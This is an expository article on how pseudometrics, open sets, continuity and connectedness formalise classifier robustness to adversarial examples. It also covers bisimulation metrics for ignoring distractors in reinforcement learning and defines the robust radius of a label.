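# Pseudometrics and topology in machine learning robustness

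## Distance, open sets, continuity and connectedness

A classifier is a program that gives each input, such as a picture or a computer file, a label from a fixed list. It is robust when inputs that count as similar receive the same label. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness in machine learning more broadly, as the relative stability of one thing under changes to another. For a classifier, this means the label should stay fixed when the input changes slightly. Topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness and continuity, provides exact terms for "slightly" and "stay fixed". A pseudometric is a distance that may be zero between two different inputs, so it can represent changes that make no difference.

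Handwritten digits are the standard example. *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses a neural network that reads a picture one row of pixels at a time. After training on 55,000 greyscale pictures of digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, it labelled 96% of 10,000 new pictures correctly. Noise of at most 0.07 on each pixel was enough to make it give wrong digits. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so this is at most 7% of the range. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) describes work by Papernot and colleagues, who altered only a small subset of the pixels in a picture. A "4" could then be classified as a "7", while human observers kept to their original answer.

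A classifier that changes its label after a small change to the input is not always wrong. Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, show a handwritten 5 that a classifier may well label correctly, but that small changes might move into the class of 3s. A person might also change the label of a digit so close to the border. Any definition of this failure therefore needs a standard for the correct label and for what counts as a small change.

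### Inputs, labels and the oracle

The input space X is the set of all inputs the classifier can accept. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Gao and Qi (2016) take X to be all lists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255 for the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection. Nearly all of those lists look like television static, and how a classifier labels static matters little. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) therefore requires good behaviour only on realistic images. The inputs on which a classifier has to behave well, such as these images, form the set of allowed inputs.

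The oracle is the person or process whose labels count as correct. Wang and colleagues assume that it serves one task and makes no errors. For photographs, the oracle is usually a group of human annotators, but for other tasks it can be a machine. For instance, a program can check whether a PDF file is malicious by opening it in a virtual machine and watching what it does. This is slow, so people train a classifier as a faster substitute.

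Write f₁ for the classifier and f₂ for the oracle, both functions from X to a set of labels. An adversarial example for a correctly labelled input x is an input x' that meets three conditions:

- x' counts as similar to x;
- the oracle gives both the same label, f₂(x') = f₂(x);
- the classifier does not, f₁(x') ≠ f₁(x).

Most earlier definitions of an adversarial example had no oracle and required only a small change to the input and a new label from the classifier. Wang and colleagues added the oracle because those definitions would include the borderline 5 even if it had really become a 3. The requirement that the classifier label x correctly also matters, because without it the other conditions guarantee only that the classifier errs on one of the two inputs, possibly x.

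"Counts as similar" is still undefined. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) defines an adversarial example in terms of a metric on the inputs, so the same altered picture can be adversarial under one metric but not under another.

### Metrics

The usual candidates compare two pictures pixel by pixel. For pictures x and x' with n pixels each, the ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance,

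ℓ2(x, x') = √((x₁ − x'₁)² + … + (xₙ − x'ₙ)²),

and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any one pixel,

ℓ∞(x, x') = max(|x₁ − x'₁|, …, |xₙ − x'ₙ|).

Both are ℓp distances, computed by raising the pixel differences to the power p, adding them up and taking the p-th root. Setting p = 1 gives the sum of the differences, and ℓ∞ is the limit as p grows. Researchers also use ℓ0, which counts the pixels that differ and does not fit the formula. Wang and colleagues' list of attacks on image classifiers includes ones by Goodfellow and colleagues, who measured change by ℓ∞, by Szegedy and colleagues, who used ℓ2, and by Papernot and colleagues, who used ℓ0.

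The choice of distance can change which of two images is closer to the original. Suppose every pixel of a 784-pixel digit is shifted by 0.07. The ℓ∞ distance from the original is 0.07, and the ℓ2 distance is 0.07 × √784 = 1.96. If instead a single pixel changes from black (0) to white (1), both distances are 1. The shifted image is therefore much closer to the original than the image with one changed pixel under ℓ∞, but farther from it under ℓ2. Thresholds also don't carry over from one distance to the other. Hornischer illustrates similarity with an ℓ2 distance below 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an even shift across a 784-pixel digit would have to stay under 0.0036 per pixel to meet that threshold, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level grey scale.

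All these distances are metrics. A metric d assigns a number to every pair of points and obeys four rules:

- it is never negative, d(x, y) ≥ 0;
- it is symmetric, d(x, y) = d(y, x);
- it satisfies the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so that a detour through y never shortens the trip;
- it is zero between a point and itself and between no other pair.

### Pseudometrics

The last rule fits human judgments of similarity poorly. Wang and colleagues point out that annotators deciding whether a picture shows a "0" do not need to consider the background pixels. Changing one of those pixels produces a different point of X but makes no difference to the task. A distance that reflects this must be zero between the two pictures, even though they are different.

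A pseudometric is a distance function d that is non-negative and symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and satisfies d(x, x) = 0 for every x. Unlike a metric, it can also be zero for two different points. Wang and colleagues leave d(x, x) = 0 off their list of conditions, but without it, a function that equals 1 for every pair of inputs, including an input paired with itself, would qualify as a pseudometric. MathWorld includes the condition and gives an example in which the distance between two functions is the absolute difference of their values at 0. The sine function and its square are then at distance zero, since both equal 0 at that point.

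By the triangle inequality, if d(x, y) = 0 and d(y, z) = 0, then d(x, z) ≤ 0 + 0, so x and z are also at distance zero. If d(x, y) = 0, then x and y are the same distance from every point z, because d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) = d(y, z), and the same holds with x and y exchanged. Merging all points at distance zero from one another into a single point therefore gives an ordinary metric space.

Đuro Kurepa, who is often credited with introducing pseudometric spaces in 1934, defined a different generalization of metric spaces. Mamuzić (1994), in *Remark on Some Abstract Distance Spaces*, quotes his definition of "espaces pseudo-distanciés", in which distances can be elements of any ordered set rather than numbers, and take their smallest value only between identical points. For the modern sense of the term, Mamuzić refers to John Kelley's 1955 textbook *General Topology*.

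### A picture with two features

A toy example shows what a pseudometric does. Let an input be a pair (s, b) of numbers between 0 and 1, where s describes the shape of a digit and b describes its background. As s increases from 0 to 1, the stroke bends gradually from a clean 3 to a clean 5, and as b increases from 0 to 1, the background brightens from black to grey. The input space is then a square, with shape on the horizontal axis and background on the vertical axis.

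A person judges similarity by shape alone. The person's distance is

d₂((s, b), (s', b')) = |s − s'|.

The pictures (0.3, 0) and (0.3, 1) have the same shape and opposite backgrounds, and d₂ puts them at distance zero. Between (0.3, 0) and (0.5, 0.9) the distance is 0.2, all of it from the shape. If one merges the pictures at distance zero, each vertical line of the square shrinks to a point and what is left is a segment of shapes from 0 to 1. Now suppose a classifier uses the background too, and let its distance be the larger of the two differences,

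d₁((s, b), (s', b')) = max(|s − s'|, |b − b'|).

This is the ℓ∞ distance on the square, and it is a metric. Both d₁ and d₂ are defined by choosing the features that matter and measuring the distance between points using only those features. The same construction yields pseudometrics from the feature maps of real classifiers.

### Open balls and topologies

The open ball of radius r around x, written B(x, r), consists of all points at distance less than r from x. Under ℓ2 a ball in the square is a round disc, and under d₁ it is a smaller square with sides of length 2r. Under d₂ it is a vertical strip of width 2r that runs from the bottom edge of the input space to the top, because the background adds nothing to the distance. (Near the border of the input space, part of the ball is cut off.)

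A set U is open if every point of U has some ball around it that lies inside U. The radius may differ from point to point and may shrink towards the edge of the set. Under d₁, the pictures with s < 0.5 form an open set. For example, the ball of radius 0.01 around a picture with s = 0.49 lies inside the set. The pictures with s ≤ 0.5 do not form an open set, because every ball around a picture with s = 0.5 contains pictures with s > 0.5.

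The collection of all open sets is the topology of the distance. It contains the empty set and the whole space, the union of any number of its members, and the intersection of any finite number of them. The intersection of infinitely many open sets need not be open. For example, the strips of radius 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on around s = 0.5 are all open under d₂, but their intersection is the line s = 0.5, which is not open. Course texts such as MIT's *18.901 Spring 2025 Lecture Notes* (2025) define a topology by these three properties, without mentioning distance. Pichler and Tagliaferri do the same, which lets them specify the open sets directly.

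Under d₂, an open set that contains a picture also contains every other picture of the same shape, because any ball around the first picture includes them all. The open sets of d₂ are therefore unions of complete vertical lines. Under any metric, a set containing a single picture is closed, meaning that its complement is open. Under d₂, a closed set that contains a picture must also contain all the pictures that differ from it only in background.

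One topology is finer than another if it has all of the other's open sets and possibly more; the other is then coarser. In the example, the topology of d₁, which takes the background into account, is finer than that of d₂. If a set U is open under d₂, then for each picture (s, b) in U, some strip of radius r around the picture lies inside U. Every picture within d₁-distance r of (s, b) differs from it in shape by less than r, so it lies in that strip and therefore in U. Hence U is also open under d₁. However, the set of pictures with b < 0.5 is open under d₁ but not under d₂, because every strip contains pictures with b = 1.

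In general, adding a feature never shortens distances of this kind, so balls of a given radius never grow and usually shrink. Smaller balls fit inside more sets, so the topology becomes finer, or stays the same if the feature is redundant, as s² would be alongside s. Wang and colleagues define "finer" in the same way, but in the proof of one corollary they mistakenly treat the topology with fewer features as the finer one.

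Two different metrics can also have the same open sets. For pictures of n pixels, ℓ∞ ≤ ℓ2 ≤ √n · ℓ∞. Each ball of either distance therefore contains a smaller ball of the other around the same centre, so a set that is open under one is open under both. Hornischer uses the general fact that all distances derived from a norm (a measure of a vector's length) yield the same topology on lists of n numbers. The factor of 28 between the two distances on the noisy digit does not affect this topology. The count ℓ0 does not come from a norm. Its ball of radius 1/2 around a picture contains only that picture, so every set is open and the topology is the finest possible.

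Hornischer also suggests that the topology of human similarity is arguably coarser than the usual one on pixel values, because a small enough change to the pixels should never take a picture out of the range a person finds similar. This is true in the toy example, but for real pictures and people it is an assumption, though a natural one.

### Continuity

Informally, a function is continuous if small changes to its input produce only small changes to its output. Let f be a function from a space with distance d to a space with distance e. It is continuous at x if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that d(x, x') < δ implies e(f(x), f(x')) < ε. Here ε is the tolerance for the output and δ is the tolerance for the input, which may depend on x as well as on ε.

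An equivalent definition of continuity does not use distances. A function f is continuous everywhere if, for every open set V of outputs, the inputs that f sends into V form an open set. This implies the definition with ε and δ, because the outputs within ε of f(x) form an open set, so the inputs that f sends there also form an open set, which contains a ball of some radius δ around x. Conversely, suppose the ε and δ condition holds and f(x) lies in an open set V. Then V contains a ball of some radius ε around f(x), and the matching δ gives a ball around x that f sends into V, so the inputs that f sends into V form an open set.

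Whether a function is continuous depends on how we measure the distance between inputs. The function that returns the background b of a picture is continuous under d₁, since we can take δ = ε. Under d₂ it is continuous nowhere, because any picture's background can be changed by at least 0.5 without moving any distance, so no δ works for ε = 0.5. More generally, a continuous function with numerical values must give the same value to any two inputs at distance zero, because they are closer than every δ and so their values must differ by less than every ε. A finer topology on the inputs makes more functions continuous. When the outputs are labels, with different labels at distance 1, we can ask how far one can move from an input before the label changes. This distance is called the robust radius.

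### Connectedness

A set is connected if it cannot be split into two non-empty, non-overlapping parts that are both open within the set. A part is open within the set if each of its points has a ball around it in which every point of the set belongs to that part. Two separate islands, taken together as one set, are therefore not connected. A set A is path-connected if any two of its points x and x' are joined by a path in A, which is a continuous function p from the interval [0, 1] to A with p(0) = x and p(1) = x'. A single island is path-connected if one can walk between any two points on it without leaving it.

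Every path-connected set is connected. A connected set can fail to be path-connected, but only if it is rather contrived. An example is the graph of sin(1/t) for t > 0 together with the piece of the vertical axis between −1 and 1. The graph swings up and down ever faster as it nears the axis. The set is connected because no open sets separate the two pieces, but it is not path-connected because no path joins them.

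The full square of shapes and backgrounds is path-connected, since a straight line joins any two pictures. Removing the pictures with s between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves two blocks that are separate under both d₁ and d₂. Removing the pictures with b between 0.4 and 0.6 instead leaves two separate blocks under d₁, one dark and one light, but a path-connected set under d₂. For example, a path that stays at (0.3, 0.2) for the first half of the time and at (0.3, 0.8) for the second half is continuous under d₂, because the distance between the two points is zero. A set that is connected in one topology stays connected in every coarser one, because the coarser topology has fewer open sets with which to split it.

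For real pictures, path-connectedness of the allowed inputs would mean that any realistic image can be turned into any other by changing the pixel values continuously, with every image along the way realistic too. Hornischer finds this intuitively plausible and does not argue for it further. Path-connectedness also requires pixel values to form a continuum. Computers typically store 256 levels per pixel, so the stored pictures form a finite set, and two different ones are at least 1/255 apart in ℓ2 when values run from 0 to 1. Each stored picture is then an open set on its own, and no collection of two or more is connected. For finite collections, sequences of small steps must replace paths.

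## Building a pseudometric on inputs

In the toy example, the person's distance used only the number for shape and ignored the number for background. Real pictures do not come with these numbers, so building a pseudometric for them requires another way to specify which differences to ignore. This can be a trained network, a known symmetry, a sorting of inputs into groups, or a model of what happens next.

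### Feature maps

A feature map g turns an input into the quantities on which a classifier or a person bases a decision. Given a distance d between features, the formula

d'(x, y) = d(g(x), g(y))

defines a pseudometric on the inputs. Each rule for d' is the same rule for d, applied to the features. The triangle inequality, for instance, holds because d(g(x), g(z)) ≤ d(g(x), g(y)) + d(g(y), g(z)). If d is a metric, distance zero means that the two inputs have identical features, g(x) = g(y). In the toy example, g(s, b) = s gives the person's distance d₂, and the map that keeps both numbers gives d₁.

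For a neural network, g can be everything the network computes before its last layer. Suppose the network begins by computing 50 weighted sums of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit. The pixels can then change in at least 734 independent directions without affecting any of the sums, so d' is zero for many pairs of different images.

The formula does not ensure that the map keeps the right features. A map that keeps the background and drops the shape also yields a pseudometric, but one that puts images of a 3 and a 5 at distance zero if their backgrounds match. Wang and colleagues therefore give the classifier and the oracle separate feature maps.

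### Symmetries

Sometimes people know in advance which changes are irrelevant. For example, turning a molecule around does not make it a different substance. A group G is a set of transformations that includes leaving everything alone, the reverse of each transformation, and the combined effect of any two. All the inputs that G can make out of x form the orbit of x. The distance

d_G(x, y) = inf over t in G of d(x, t·y)

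compares x with every transformed version of y and takes the closest. (The infimum, inf, is the smallest of these distances or, if there is no smallest, the value they approach from above.)

For lists of three numbers, let G consist of the cyclic shifts, which move every entry zero, one or two places to the right, wrapping around at the end. The ℓ2 distance between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) is √2, but shifting the second list by two places turns it into the first, so d_G = 0. The three shifts of (1, 1, 0) lie at distances 1, √3 and 1 from (1, 0, 0), so d_G between these two lists is 1.

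This formula gives a pseudometric if the group preserves distance, meaning that d(t·x, t·y) = d(x, y) for every t. Symmetry holds because undoing t on both sides turns d(x, t·y) into d(t⁻¹·x, y). For the triangle inequality, take any t and u in G. Then

d(x, tu·z) ≤ d(x, t·y) + d(t·y, tu·z) = d(x, t·y) + d(y, u·z).

The left side is at least d_G(x, z), and we can choose t and u to make the right side arbitrarily close to d_G(x, y) + d_G(y, z).

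Changes of brightness do not preserve distance. Let G be the group that multiplies all pixels by a positive factor, and take the two-pixel pictures x = (1, 0) and y = (1, 1). The smallest distance from x to a rescaled y is 0.71, but the smallest distance from y to a rescaled x is 1, so d_G is not symmetric. *Banach-like metrics and metrics of compact sets* (2007) starts from a more general formula that transforms both inputs and reduces to d_G when the group preserves distance. For brightness changes, this formula gives zero for every pair, because any two pictures can be darkened towards black. *Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory* (2023) uses a still more general distance that adds up several jumps between orbits. This distance always satisfies the triangle inequality, but here it would also be zero for every pair.

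Distance zero means that x and y lie in the same orbit if G is finite, but if G is infinite, the images of y under G may come arbitrarily close to x without reaching it. *Projections in Lipschitz-free spaces induced by group actions* (2021) describes the inputs at distance zero from x as the closure of its orbit, which is the orbit together with all the points it comes arbitrarily close to. For example, suppose G rotates a circle by whole numbers of radians. A full turn is 2π radians, so repeated steps never return exactly to the start, but they come arbitrarily close to every point of the circle. All points are therefore at distance zero from one another, even though they form infinitely many orbits. *Banach-like metrics and metrics of compact sets* rules out distinct orbits at distance zero by requiring orbits to be compact, which for lists of n numbers means closed and bounded. The circle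 example meets this requirement if G includes rotations by every angle, because the whole circle is then a single orbit.

The group also has to suit the task. A half-turn makes a 6 into a 9, so a pseudometric that ignores all rotations cannot separate those digits. In other tasks, the correct output changes with the input. For example, rotating a molecule also rotates the forces on its atoms. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) redefines robustness for such tasks, where two inputs with d_G = 0 can have different correct outputs.

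Searching through a large group for the best match can be slow. An alternative is to use a feature map that gives the same output for every member of an orbit. If G contains all reorderings of a list, sorting the list is such a map, and the ℓ2 distance between the sorted lists equals d_G exactly. If G contains only cyclic shifts, sorting can lose information that d_G preserves. It gives the same result for (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2), although no shift turns one into the other and d_G = √2. *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory* (2026) measures how well a map preserves d_G by its distortion, the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which it stretches distances. The best possible value is 1, which sorting achieves for the group of all reorderings. For cyclic shifts, sorting has a smallest factor of zero, so its distortion is infinite.

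### Partitions into classes

A partition divides the inputs into classes that do not overlap. It gives a pseudometric directly:

D(x, y) = 0 if x and y are in the same class, and 1 otherwise.

The triangle inequality could fail only if D(x, z) = 1 while D(x, y) = D(y, z) = 0. But then x and z would both be in the same class as y, so D(x, z) would be 0. The ball of radius 1 around an input is its whole class, and the open sets are the unions of classes.

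The true labels give a natural partition, in which all 3s form one class and all 5s another. Suppose two inputs count as similar when D is below 1. An adversarial example for a correctly labelled 3 is then any other 3 that the classifier gets wrong, however different the two pictures look. If the classifier gets at least one input right in every class, every error is an adversarial example, so having no adversarial examples under this pseudometric is equivalent to perfect accuracy. The distance is also of little use in practice, because computing it for two new pictures requires their true labels.

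A finer partition avoids this. For instance, one class could contain all compressed and resized copies of the same photograph. Robustness then requires the copies to receive the same label, and one can check this without knowing what the photograph shows. But two inputs are either in the same class or in different classes, so a partition doesn't distinguish a slightly different photograph from a completely different one.

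### Sums and maxima

If d and e are pseudometrics on the same inputs, so are d + e and max(d, e). The triangle inequality holds for the maximum because d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z) ≤ max(d, e)(x, y) + max(d, e)(y, z), and the same bound holds for e(x, z). Both combinations put two inputs at distance zero exactly when d and e both do. One can also multiply d and e by positive weights before combining them, for instance to count a change of shape ten times as much as a change of background. Since max(d, e) ≤ d + e ≤ 2 max(d, e), the sum and the maximum have the same open sets.

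The minimum does not work because it can violate the triangle inequality. It would count two pictures as close if they match in shape or in background. In the toy example, (0, 0) and (0, 1) have the same shape, and (0, 1) and (1, 1) have the same background, so both pairs are at distance 0. But (0, 0) and (1, 1) differ by 1 in both shape and background, so their distance is 1, which is more than 0 + 0.

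### Merging points at distance zero

A continuous numerical function takes the same value at any two inputs at distance zero, and a continuous classifier f likewise gives them the same label. The proof for f takes the distance between any two different labels to be 1. If d(x, x') = 0, continuity at x with a tolerance of 1/2 implies that f(x') is less than 1/2 away from f(x), so f(x') = f(x).

The quotient is the metric space formed by merging all inputs at distance zero from each other. If [x] denotes the merged point that contains x, the distance between merged points is d̄([x], [y]) = d(x, y). A continuous classifier f gives the same label to every input in a merged point, so F([x]) = f(x) defines a classifier F on the quotient. F is continuous because any δ that works for f also works for F. Conversely, the same formula turns any continuous classifier F on the quotient into a continuous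 classifier f on the inputs, so the continuous classifiers on the two spaces correspond one to one.

Under the person's distance in the toy example, the quotient is the segment of shapes, so a continuous classifier cannot use the background. Under d_G, a continuous classifier must give every shifted version of a list the same label. A classifier can ignore these differences and still be discontinuous. For example, one that outputs "3" for s < 0.5 and "5" otherwise ignores the background but is discontinuous at s = 0.5.

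Every pseudometric d can be constructed from a feature map. The map sends x to its class [x] in the quotient, and d̄ is the distance between features.

### Where the triangle inequality fails

Programs often compare feature vectors by the angle θ between them, regardless of their lengths, commonly using one minus the cosine similarity, 1 − cos θ. This function is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when two vectors point in the same direction, but it isn't a pseudometric because it violates the triangle inequality. For three vectors in a plane at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, the outer two are at distance 1 − cos 90° = 1, which is more than the sum of the two distances between neighbouring vectors, 2(1 − cos 45°) ≈ 0.586.

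Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* that 1 − cos θ is half the squared ℓ2 distance between vectors of length 1. It can violate the triangle inequality because squared distances do so even on a line: the squared distances between the points 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 1 and 4. Taking the square root restores the inequality, since √(2 − 2 cos θ) is the ordinary ℓ2 distance between the two vectors after rescaling both to length 1. For the three vectors above, it gives 0.765, 0.765 and 1.414. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) also uses the angle itself, which satisfies the triangle inequality too. One reason to avoid both alternatives is speed. According to *Accelerating Spherical k-Means* (2021), a square root takes 10 to 50 processor cycles, and the trigonometric functions needed for angles take 60 to 100.

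The distance 1 − cos θ violates the triangle inequality, and how much this matters depends on the use. Every ball under 1 − cos θ is also a ball under the angle θ, with a different radius, so both give the same open sets and continuous functions. But arguments that add distances fail. Two steps of less than 0.3 each can lead to a distance of 1, so adding the guarantees for each step can greatly underestimate the total distance.

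Learned distances can also violate the triangle inequality. In *PAMD*, Roh, Bae and Choi (2026) train a network to weight the differences between two feature vectors, with weights that depend on the pair. Fixed weights would give a metric. But suppose three points differ only in one feature, where their values are 0, 1 and 2, and the network gives that feature a weight of 0.25 for neighbouring points and 0.81 for the outer pair. Each neighbouring pair is then √0.25 = 0.5 apart, while the outer pair is √(0.81 × 4) = 1.8 apart, which is more than the sum of the two shorter distances. Roh and colleagues do not require the triangle inequality. They also add a small constant under the square root for numerical stability, which makes the distance from a point to itself slightly positive.

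Even with a true metric, inputs cannot be merged just because they are close, since closeness is not transitive. If x and y are at distance zero, and so are y and z, then x and z are too, but the same does not hold for distances below ε. With ε = 0.1, the shape 0.38 is close to both 0.30 and 0.46, but those two are not close to each other. Merging every close pair would also merge all inputs linked by a chain of close pairs, which would shrink the whole segment of shapes to a single point. A person's inability to tell two inputs apart can also fail to be transitive.

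### Behaviour

A program that chooses actions, such as a robot controller, can face two situations that look different but call for the same behaviour. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. Taking action a in state s yields a reward r(s, a) and leads to a next state with probabilities P(· | s, a). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest expected total reward that a policy can achieve starting from s, where a reward received t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ < 1.

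A bisimulation is a partition of the states in which two states share a class only if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to each class with the same probability. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same class. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) explains the name by the idea that bisimilar processes can simulate each other.

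Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, object that this is too strict. If two states lead to a reward with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5001, they are not bisimilar, although in practice the difference hardly matters. The 0-or-1 distance of the partition has the same defect. They replace it with a pseudometric that satisfies the fixed-point equation

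d(s, s') = max over a of [ c_R |r(s, a) − r(s', a)| + c_T K_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | s', a)) ].

Here rewards lie between 0 and 1, and c_R and c_T are weights that add up to at most 1. K_d is the Kantorovich distance between two probability distributions, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, where the distance from state u to state v is d(u, v). Because K_d depends on d, d appears on both sides of the equation. To solve it, one starts with d = 0 for every pair, computes the right side, substitutes the result for d, and repeats. After n rounds the error is at most c_T to the power n, so with c_T = 0.9, 44 rounds bring it below 0.01.

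A small example with a single action illustrates the equation. Let states u and v always return to themselves, with reward 0 in u and 1 in v. States s and t give no reward. From s the process moves to v with probability 0.5 and otherwise to u, and from t it moves to v with probability 0.6 and otherwise to u. Take c_R = 0.1 and c_T = 0.9. Then d(u, v) = 0.1 + 0.9 d(u, v), so d(u, v) = 1. To turn the distribution after s into the one after t, we move 0.1 of probability from u to v, a distance of 1, so d(s, t) = 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. As the two probabilities approach each other, d(s, t) shrinks smoothly to zero.

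Ferns and colleagues prove that d(s, s') = 0 exactly when s and s' are bisimilar. They also prove that c_R |V*(s) − V*(s')| ≤ d(s, s') if γ is at most c_T, so states that are close together have similar values. In the example with γ = 0.9, the values of s and t are 4.5 and 5.4, so the left side of the bound is 0.1 × |4.5 − 5.4| = 0.09, which equals the distance.

To shrink a large process, Ferns and colleagues choose some seed states and group each with the states less than ε away. The result depends on the seeds because closeness is not transitive. The value of a group differs from that of any state in it by at most 2ε / (c_R(1 − γ)). This bound is weak when γ is near 1. With the weights above and ε = 0.01, it allows an error of 2, although no value can exceed 10.

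### Ignoring distractors

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from rewards, use these pseudometrics to make programs ignore irrelevant parts of a picture. A typical test shows a simulated robot in front of an unrelated video. Luo and colleagues describe each observation by a relevant state, such as the robot's posture, and noise, such as the current video frame. In their model, the noise changes independently of the actions and does not affect the rewards, and they prove that two observations with the same relevant state are therefore at bisimulation distance zero.

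The proof is by induction on the rounds of the fixed-point computation. All distances start at zero. Suppose that after some round, any two observations with the same relevant state are still at distance zero. Two such observations have equal rewards, so the first term is zero in the next round. They also have the same probability of leading to each next relevant state, so one can match the possible next observations of one with those of the other that have the same relevant state. Matched observations are at distance zero, so the second term is zero too. The output of a classifier or policy that is continuous under this pseudometric therefore cannot depend on the video.

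This guarantee holds only for the exact pseudometric, which takes a maximum over all actions. That maximum is hard to compute when actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, so most methods average over the current policy's actions instead. Luo and colleagues show that this average can separate observations that differ only in the video. Suppose two actions are equally good in the long run but give different immediate rewards. An optimal policy may choose one action in front of one background and the other in front of another. The average rewards then differ, so the distance between the observations can be positive.

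Averaging rewards over a policy's actions can also hide differences between states. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the policy chooses between actions a₀ and a₁ in one state and between a₀ and a₂ in another, each with probability 1/2. In both states a₀ gives reward 0 and the other action gives 1. The average reward is 1/2 in both, and the distance between the states is zero although the policy acts differently in them. If the two states were merged, no policy could treat them differently. Zhang and colleagues instead choose an action independently in each state, take the absolute difference between the rewards, and average over the choices. This change improved two existing methods, but the new distance is not a pseudometric because a state can have a nonzero distance from itself.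 For the first state, two independent choices give different rewards half of the time, so its distance from itself is at least 1/2.

In practice, a program also has to learn these distances from experience. It trains an encoder φ, which turns each picture into a short list of numbers called features, so that the distance between φ(x) and φ(y) is close to the behavioural distance between x and y. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes the usual training goal as minimising the average squared difference between the two distances. Luo and colleagues tested five such methods in 370 combinations of task and noise. They compared them with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, and DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict the next reward and the next features. Neither fits a behavioural distance, but both did well. On a hard task in which a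 simulated finger turns an object, adding a step that rescales the features raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 out of 1,000. SimSR, the best of the five distance-based methods on tasks of this kind, scored 917 with the same step.

To isolate the effect of the distance, Luo and colleagues trained some encoders on the distance goal alone. They scored encoders by (N − P)/(N + P), where P is the average distance between the features of observations with the same relevant state but different noise, and N is the average for randomly chosen pairs. The score is 1 if the encoder puts all observations with the same relevant state at distance zero and still separates others. Encoders trained only on the distance goal removed some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict the next features. Adding the distance goal to the prediction goal generally brought no improvement.

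Roh and colleagues report larger benefits from changing how the encoder's features are compared. Their pair-dependent weights raised the average score of DBC, a distance-based method, from 350 to 524 on a running robot task and from 33 to 181 on a hopping robot task. With a video in the background, the modified method still scored well above the original on the running task. Scores fell when they let an unrestricted network compute the distance. That network matched the behavioural target even with a frozen encoder, so training put little pressure on the encoder to ignore anything. These results show that the choice of distance matters within distance-based methods. They are weaker evidence for using behavioural distances at all, since DBC performed worst in Luo and colleagues' comparison, and Roh and colleagues did not run a fully controlled comparison with stronger recent methods.

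Later work has taken the underlying idea in other directions. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) compares states by the outcomes of whole skills instead of single actions. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) uses the policy-based equation as background for studying language-model agents.

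## What it means for a label to stay stable

A pseudometric gives the distance between two inputs. To judge a classifier with it, one asks how far an input can move before its label changes. Let A be the set of allowed inputs, d a pseudometric on A and f a classifier. The robust radius of an input x is

R(x) = inf { d(x, x') : x' in A and f(x') ≠ f(x) },

the distance from x to the nearest allowed input with a different label. If f gives every allowed input the same label, R(x) is infinite.

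In the square of shapes and backgrounds, suppose f outputs "3" for s < 0.5 and "5" otherwise, and we measure distance by shape alone. A picture with s = 0.3 has a robust radius of 0.2, and one with s = 0.49 has a radius of 0.01. A picture with s = 0.5 has radius 0, because there are pictures labeled "3" arbitrarily close to it. The radius also depends on which inputs are allowed. If we exclude the pictures strictly between s = 0.4 and s = 0.6, the nearest "5" to a picture with s = 0.3 has s = 0.6, and the radius grows to 0.3.

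A label can be wrong even when its robust radius is large. For example, a classifier may label a clear 5 as a "3" and do the same for every similar picture. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provably robust networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that the guarantees concern stability, not correctness.

### Fixed and variable radii

A classifier is robust at x with radius ε if

for all x' in A: d(x, x') < ε implies f(x') = f(x).

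This holds exactly when R(x) ≥ ε. (Brau and colleagues write ≤ in place of <, which matters only for inputs at distance exactly ε.) There are two ways to extend the condition from one input to all of them:

- Fixed-radius robustness: there is an ε > 0 such that for all x in A and all x' in A, d(x, x') < ε implies f(x') = f(x).
- Variable-radius robustness: for all x in A there is an ε > 0 such that for all x' in A, d(x, x') < ε implies f(x') = f(x).

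The two definitions differ only in the order of "there is" and "for all x". The first requires a single number that works for every input, while the second allows a different number for each input. Hornischer calls the first version uniform and the second non-uniform.

If we remove only the pictures with s = 0.5 from the square, the classifier above has variable-radius robustness, since every remaining picture has the positive radius |s − 0.5|. It lacks fixed-radius robustness because these radii come arbitrarily close to zero. If we instead remove everything strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, every radius is at least 0.2, so the classifier has both. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) similarly notes that, for networks that accept all lists of real numbers, fixed-radius robustness would need a strip of width ε between classes where either label is acceptable, and that ordinary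 training is unlikely to produce one.

### Continuity and labels

With different labels at distance 1, as before, a classifier f is continuous at x exactly when R(x) > 0. If f is continuous at x, an output tolerance of 1/2 allows only the label f(x), so the label is constant on a ball of some radius δ > 0 around x. Conversely, if the label is constant on a ball of radius r > 0 around x, then δ = r satisfies the definition of continuity for every tolerance. Variable-radius robustness on A is therefore the same as continuity at every point of A.

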